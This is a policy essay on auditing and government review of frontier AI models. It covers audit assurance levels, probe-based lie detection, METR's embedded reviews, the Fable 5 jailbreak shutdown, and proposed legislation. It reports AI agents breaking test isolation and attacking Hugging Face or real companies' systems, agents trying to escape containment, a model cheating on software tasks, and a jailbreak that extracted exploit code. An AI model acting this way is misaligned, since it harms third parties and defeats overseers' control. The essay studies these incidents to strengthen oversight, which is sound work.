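| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
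| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's workings, internal safety documents, sample logs and staff | Sloppy practice; test results the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
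| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and facilities | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's claims without checking them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing revealed no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would be little evidence about the company's other models.

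AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. But they have to assume that what they sampled is representative of the rest.

Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, with several separate teams and short-notice inspections. It might suit an agreement between the United States and China that neither side would otherwise trust.

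Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that, with large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Their cost estimates are rough, but even several million dollars a year is much less than the about $57 million the NRC charges to certify an average reactor design.

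Access, time and independence increase together across the levels, but in practice a reviewer can have a lot of one and little of another. It therefore helps to know which kinds of access matter most.

### Is deeper access always better?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many questions and answers it was given, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

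At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind that answer. Later levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one closest to the output.

The first audit measured bias, defined as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second looked for a developer who cheats by handing over the model's answer to a different question. The third used the probe to detect whether a language model was lying. The table shows how much each resource helped, measured by the reduction in average error for bias and by AUROC for the other two. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

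| Audit | Models audited | Deeper access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring bias | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helps |
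| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds little |

Bias shows up in a model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them has little need to look inside the model. But a cheating developer swaps in answers that look plausible, and a probe that saw only final answers did no better than guessing at which had been swapped, however much data or computing power it had. Faking the hidden layers as well is much harder.

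The probe needed little access to detect lies well. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A company that refused to reveal its whole model might therefore satisfy this kind of auditor by revealing one layer. The amount of access needed varied between the four models, though. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for one model and only 0.08 for another.

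The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra transcripts often lowered it slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the training examples, in which the researchers had told the models to deceive. A real auditor looking for a new kind of deception could have the same problem, and would not have the correct answers needed to notice it.

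These experiments simplify real auditing. Most of the models were tiny, and none of the simulated auditors could read internal documents, question staff or inspect training data. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which human teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded, while a team limited to an API did not. Deep access seems most valuable when someone may be hiding something, and much less valuable when the auditor only needs to measure how the model behaves.

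### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating with each other, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

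METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its review at OpenAI. The researchers spent six days there and answered seven agreed questions about events within dates OpenAI set. They could not examine related incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

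Within those limits, OpenAI gave the three reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. This was far too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

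OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the researchers questioned how the company had put together the data, it invited them back for two more visits, with a fuller set of transcripts for the last one. The extra time mattered, because on the last visit they discovered that they had misread an agent's name as the name of a project phase.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. But METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

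METR took no payment, but it still had a reason to be gentle. Its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a right to access would not have to weigh harsh criticism against the chance of being invited back.

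### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that it can't veto publication. These terms are a real improvement on those Jurkovic and his co-authors had accepted.

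METR had already been inside Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. It drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, while the NRC spends an average of 179,000 hours on a reactor design. METR's question was much narrower, but the gap gives some idea of how new this kind of review is.

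METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's private statements with its public ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had produced a large speed-up in its research, but less than a doubling. A confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible,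 but readers without the confidential version could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling.

A related disagreement was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public report would have found it much harder to dispute Anthropic's judgement.

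The public can't check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what it means.

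Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably disqualify auditors with ties like these.

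METR contradicted Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can still be critical. It is also in a better position than the Boeing engineers who reviewed their own employer's aircraft, since Anthropic doesn't pay METR's staff. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If METR found something alarming and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish a warning but couldn't stop a release or insist on staying.

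### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its own programme with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the scope of the work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

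The groups have different assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

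Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This makes the other restrictions less harmful, because if OpenAI turned down an important request for data, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions were weaker as a result.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot. Four narrow reviews by different specialists could also find things that one broad review would miss, provided that their assignments together cover the important risks.

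### What testing before release misses

Until recently, outside reviewers usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it for months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that internal use can be riskier than public use because a company may remove safeguards and let the model read private code, change experimental software or start training new models. Outsiders also get few signs of problems, because customers can't report problems with a model they have never seen.

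Lawmakers have only partly dealt with this. When Kwon and Casper compared the rules in January 2026, California and New York required developers to summarise the risks of internal use every quarter, but neither state had an independent way to check the summaries. European law appeared to cover models that companies use internally, but it let the company decide which changes were big enough to need a new assessment. A proposed US federal law would have been unenforceable until a company released the system.

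AI systems also change after testing. A developer can give a model a new tool, loosen a filter or rewrite its standing instructions without changing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues point out that each of these changes can alter what the system does, and that components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Review of the 737 MAX had a similar problem, because reviewers looked at changes one by one. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major changes as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts continuously.

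Reviewers can also examine the controls around a model. METR reports in its list of publications that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Someone testing only the finished model could not have found them.

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a more basic gap, because the harm happened during testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports the argument, since a review can't prevent harm that happens before it starts.

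California's incident-reporting law also did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company during a test. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines a "critical safety incident" mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that the part about catastrophic risk covers only what a model does outside an evaluation.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Better containment would help, but researchers told Axios that stronger security controls alone won't solve the problem as agents become more capable. Reviewers would also need to find out why the models try to get out, which means studying how the company trains them.

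Outside testing creates some of the same danger. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its Claude models had also entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company has since resumed outside cybersecurity testing, with security requirements for the evaluators. Every new group that tests a powerful model adds another test environment that could fail. Testing on the developer's premises avoids some of that duplication, but reviewers then depend on the developer's equipment and on containment that may need review too.

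## How long has government review held up AI models, and what did it achieve?

Unlike the private groups working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the US government can stop a release. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it persuaded OpenAI to launch a third to a small group of partners first. Of the three, the two meant for the general public were widely available by 9 July.

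### From 90 days to 30

The US government became interested in reviewing AI models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro reports in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the White House soon softened this position.

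President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). A May draft gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the final order, so the 90 days may come from an earlier version.

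Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The order rules out any mandatory licence, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that developers still control when they release their models.

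The 30 days end when the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the government can help choose. The public may have to wait longer.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

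Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower trick that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

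Anthropic then tested how much the trick helped an attacker. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, and the government didn't publicly identify a specific threat.

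The shutdown led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. If attackers could get the same help from weaker models anyway, the fix prevented very little harm, and it still interrupts users' work.

One of the two better arguments for the shutdown is that officials can reverse a temporary withdrawal but not an attack, so it may be sensible to pause a model while they work out how serious a report is. That could justify a pause of a few days. A 19-day pause is harder to justify, because comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a fairly quick test and Anthropic had already run a version of it by the evening of the order.

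The other argument is that the delay itself offered protection. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Such a pause could be worthwhile even if reviewers found nothing wrong, but only if agencies used the time to fix flaws. Testing this would require figures on how many they fixed before 1 July.

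Anthropic also made promises that may matter more than the classifier. It agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could find the jailbreak. Officials had no agreed scale on 12 June, and Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on how much it added to existing tools.

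### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first such request before an American model's launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos. About 20 partners got access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

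OpenAI agreed but objected, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and should not become the default. The wider release came on 9 July, as Holmberg (2026) had reported the day before in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

In between, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported the go-ahead, mentions no faults that the testers found or changes that they required. They may have found nothing serious. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, and had concluded that the model found bugs in two web browsers but could not turn them into a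 complete attack on its own.

METR, a group outside government, reported catching the top version, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Reviewers concerned only with cyberattacks would have had little reason to look for such cheating.

It is also unclear whether the government thinks it approved these models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, speaking about GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

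### How much time did this cost?

| Model | Restriction began | Access returned | Days | Customers with access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July, for everyone | 19 | None |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June, for a set of US organisations | 14, and longer for others | None until 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July, for everyone | 13 | About 20 partners |

These waits are short compared with those for medicines or reactors, but AI models also go out of date much sooner. OpenAI began releasing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That was 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview, so the public could not use GPT-5.6 for nearly a fifth of its time as OpenAI's newest model.

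Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the work to a professional standard, about double the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best score eight months earlier was 2.5%. At that rate, the top score doubles about every three months, and 19 days is about a fifth of that time.

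The lead over foreign rivals is similar in size. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A 19-day delay would cut the three-month lead by about a fifth if it also stopped development, but a company can keep training its next model while the release of the last one is delayed. The Fable 5 order may have slowed Anthropic's research somewhat, because it also locked out the company's foreign employees.

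The formal process could take longer than either of these improvised restrictions. A company that gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview would make the public wait 43 days, unless the review overlapped with testing the company was doing anyway. Sharing the model early would allow more overlap, but officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on the government's plans. The 90 days in the May draft would have been longer than the time between OpenAI's two launches.

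Companies sometimes delay their own models for about as long as government review has. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began releasing Astra 27 days later, starting with businesses. Some of that time would have gone to ordinary development anyway, so the delay was shorter than 27 days.

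### What the government kept secret

At the start of August, the White House finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House then told companies it would not publish the framework. It still had not done so by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Sources described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires detailed logs of who uses it.

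The rule excludes open models, even though a check before release matters more for them. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours. A defender of the rule could reply that open models are months behind closed ones, and that a dangerous ability will usually appear in a closed model first.

Secrecy also affects who can take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta attended the White House meeting on the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs are unhappy about being shut out. Companies that know little about the process may decide not to volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left- and right-wing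 groups that wants the framework published.

The public may also learn less from the tests. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reports that the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. There are good reasons to keep secret any details that would help someone carry out an attack, but an attacker would learn much less from whether a model passed and what its maker had to change.

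### What the critics predicted

Critics of government approval made several predictions before and during these events, and the record can test some of them.

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, predicted that review would delay AI models, citing the five to nine years the FAA takes to certify a new aircraft, though much of that time isn't delay. So far, the waits for AI models have been two or three weeks. Castro's underlying point is still reasonable, since even a one-month review is significant when developers release new models every few months.

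Castro also predicted that technical decisions would become political. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then faced a sudden shutdown, while OpenAI received a request in advance for a model that officials thought similar. The difference fits Castro's prediction, but it could also be because Fable 5 was already on sale and, according to an official, Anthropic had refused to pause its release. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government held the two companies to the same standard.

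This is close to the main complaint of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It dislikes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the present arrangement is worse in some ways, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, under a law that limits its powers. The events of June strongly support this criticism. Anthropic had only private negotiations and no established way to appeal, and the first official explanation it received was verbal evidence.

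Lyons, at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that approval can't work for AI models because their behaviour is uncertain in a way a drug's isn't: a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while people can ask a model almost anything. In Lyons's view, if even developers can't predict their own models' mistakes, a government certificate would give false security. The case of Fable 5 partly supports this, because Amazon found a way past its safeguards even after thousands of hours of testing. But those testers were mainly looking for broad failures. They concluded that none was easy to find, and no report has contradicted them. Testing can measure some risks well even if it can't show that a model is "safe".

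As evidence that companies can police themselves, Lyons notes that Anthropic kept the original Mythos from the public without any government order. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is a second example. But that same summer, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Companies sometimes restrain themselves even when it hurts them, but it would be risky to assume they always will.

The prediction that reviews will help China is harder to test with only two short delays. The record also can't settle Castro's argument that AI models resemble speech, which the United States doesn't license in advance. But the government has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, so it doesn't treat all code as speech it can't restrict.

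### The case for a power to block

Transformer argues for review on the grounds that private companies should not decide by themselves what risks everyone else bears. The victims of a cyberattack, unlike a model's customers, did not choose to use the model. Companies and their customers suffer only part of the harm from such an attack, so both may accept more risk than the public would.

Most defenders of review also dislike how the government acted in June. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress says Congress should allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and a right to go to court. It warns that a president could otherwise favour friendly companies in secret. Critics and defenders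 therefore share some views, including that Congress should set the rules. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences by order alone.

The Atlantic Council has the most detailed plan. CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after CAISI made a written finding. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. Requiring a written finding might have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because CAISI would first have had to show that the trick gave attackers more help than older models did. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since the shutdown lasted only 19 days.

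Supporters of mandatory review think a voluntary system is too unreliable. Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the June order but wants to pass his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, which would make the Energy Department review advanced systems whether or not their developers agreed. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order already provides a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is what a mandatory system would need most.

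### Where drug-style approval fits badly

*An FDA for AI?*, which Carpenter and Ezell wrote two years before these events, helps explain why they were so messy. The paper identifies four ways in which frontier AI is a poor fit for approval regulation.

First, it is hard to say what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards again before bringing it back. A regulator that approves only the underlying model may miss a dangerous change to the safeguards, while requiring approval for every version would make developers wait for permission to make small repairs.

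Another problem is the lack of a settled list of harms to test for. The June order avoids this by limiting testing to one kind of danger, which makes the test more manageable, but people learn less from a "pass".

Unlike a bad drug, which injures the people who take it, a model with dangerous abilities can harm people who have never used it, and others can copy the model or its methods. This strengthens the case for checking models before release, because withdrawing one afterward may be too late. But it also means that requiring approval in one country protects people less if the same abilities are available from another.

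Several companies often work on one AI product. An FDA applicant is responsible for a finished medicine, but an AI developer may not know what its customers will build.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better testing methods, which could make some of these problems more manageable. On that reasoning, cyberattacks are a sensible place to begin. Reviewers can test whether a model can break into a realistic network, which is much closer to a drug trial than asking whether a model will be safe in general. The NSA's secret benchmark may be a good test of this kind, but other scientists can't check it.

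### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. None has been tried, so the delays in the table are judgements based on these outlines.

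| Proposal | Depth | Power to block | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Can block dangerous models | Probably little for models that raise no alarm |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Evaluations that feed into a decision on each advanced model | No release without approval | The most predictable, because safe models wait too |
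| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Perhaps short at release, but limits on growth could slow development itself |

The difference between the first two resembles the 1962 change in drug law, after which a company needed the FDA's explicit approval and could no longer sell a new drug just because the agency hadn't objected. MONITOR would give developers a stronger reason to produce good evidence, but a slow decision would also keep out a model that deserved approval until the decision was made.

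SAFE AI proposes the deepest review. It would give evaluators a legal right to work inside a company, whereas METR depends on an invitation, and they could do much of their work before a model was finished. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Makers of medical devices seem to take more care when official review doesn't protect them from lawsuits, which suggests that this liability matters. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer.

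All three would need far more reviewers than the government has now. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Without a staff increase like the FDA's in 1992, an approval rule for AI could produce both long queues and shallow reviews.

### What California and Europe require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none, and the state doesn't approve the model, so the law causes almost no delay. It also does little to deepen review unless companies hire outside reviewers to avoid public embarrassment.

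The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which is binding and carries significant penalties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and restrict or recall the model if necessary. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

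The requirement for outside review comes from a code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through it, or if they search early enough and still can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it means a shortage of them makes review shallower instead of delaying the release.

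## How can review catch more without making everything wait?

A regulator with too few reviewers usually has either a long queue or shallow checks. It can partly avoid this by choosing more carefully what to examine deeply, when to examine it, and what happens if a problem turns up later. These choices save time but add risk elsewhere, so whether they make sense depends on the kind of harm the product could do.

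### Checking everything lightly or a few things deeply

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, combines a light check of every registration with a deeper check of some. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier on its hazards. ECHA checks every dossier for completeness, normally within three weeks, but this check doesn't assess the quality of the information. ECHA gives only some dossiers a full compliance check, in which its staff judge whether the data meet the law's requirements. It does this after registration, so the chemical can already be on sale.

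ECHA originally had to check at least 5% of dossiers. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising this minimum to 20% in each tonnage band. By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of those submitted, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

Many of the dossiers that ECHA checks have gaps. The National Law Review reports that in 2024 the agency carried out 313 compliance checks and sent companies 208 decisions demanding more data. That suggests about two-thirds of the checked dossiers failed, although some of the decisions may have come from checks begun a year earlier. The rate for all dossiers is probably lower, because ECHA picks the ones that look weakest. In *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*, ECHA's director made the same point about the first round of checks.

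Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concentrates on new substances instead. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)* covers 38 checks completed since 2021, six of which led to demands for more data. In 2025 HSE completed another 13 checks and issued draft decisions after six of them. About a quarter of all these checks therefore led to a demand or a draft decision, but the share may be different for old substances. To learn how many unchecked dossiers have gaps, a regulator would have to check some at random.

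Random checks can also deter companies from cutting corners. Suppose skipping a toxicity study saves a company €500,000, and getting caught costs it €4 million in fines and lost sales. A company that cares only about money will do the study if the regulator has more than a 12.5% chance of catching it.

The regulator has 100 dossiers to check and 100 weeks of staff time. If it spends a week on each dossier and notices a skipped study 5% of the time, the expected penalty is €200,000 and the company skips the study. If it instead picks 20 dossiers at random, spends five weeks on each and notices a skipped study 90% of the time, a company that skips the study has an 18% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is then €720,000, so the company does the study. But if a one-week check would find a skipped study 30% of the time, the regulator should spend a week on every dossier.

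REACH's weakness is its small penalty for missing data. When ECHA finds a gap, it orders the company to supply the data by a deadline. A company that skips a required study therefore loses very little if it has to do the study years later, and it may never have to. If that were the only consequence, random checks would deter almost nobody. ChemRadar reports that when ECHA followed up its demands on 241 substances in 2025, about 70% of companies had sent the data, and the agency referred the other 30% of cases to national authorities for enforcement. The data were useful, since ECHA recommended that governments consider further controls in over 15% of the cases where it received them.

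Targeted checks can still find failing dossiers that a random draw would mostly miss. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file alone, and almost all failed. But companies can learn what makes a dossier look suspicious and change those features without improving the science. A regulator should probably target most of its deep checks and choose the rest at random.

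### Review that lightens as evidence gathers

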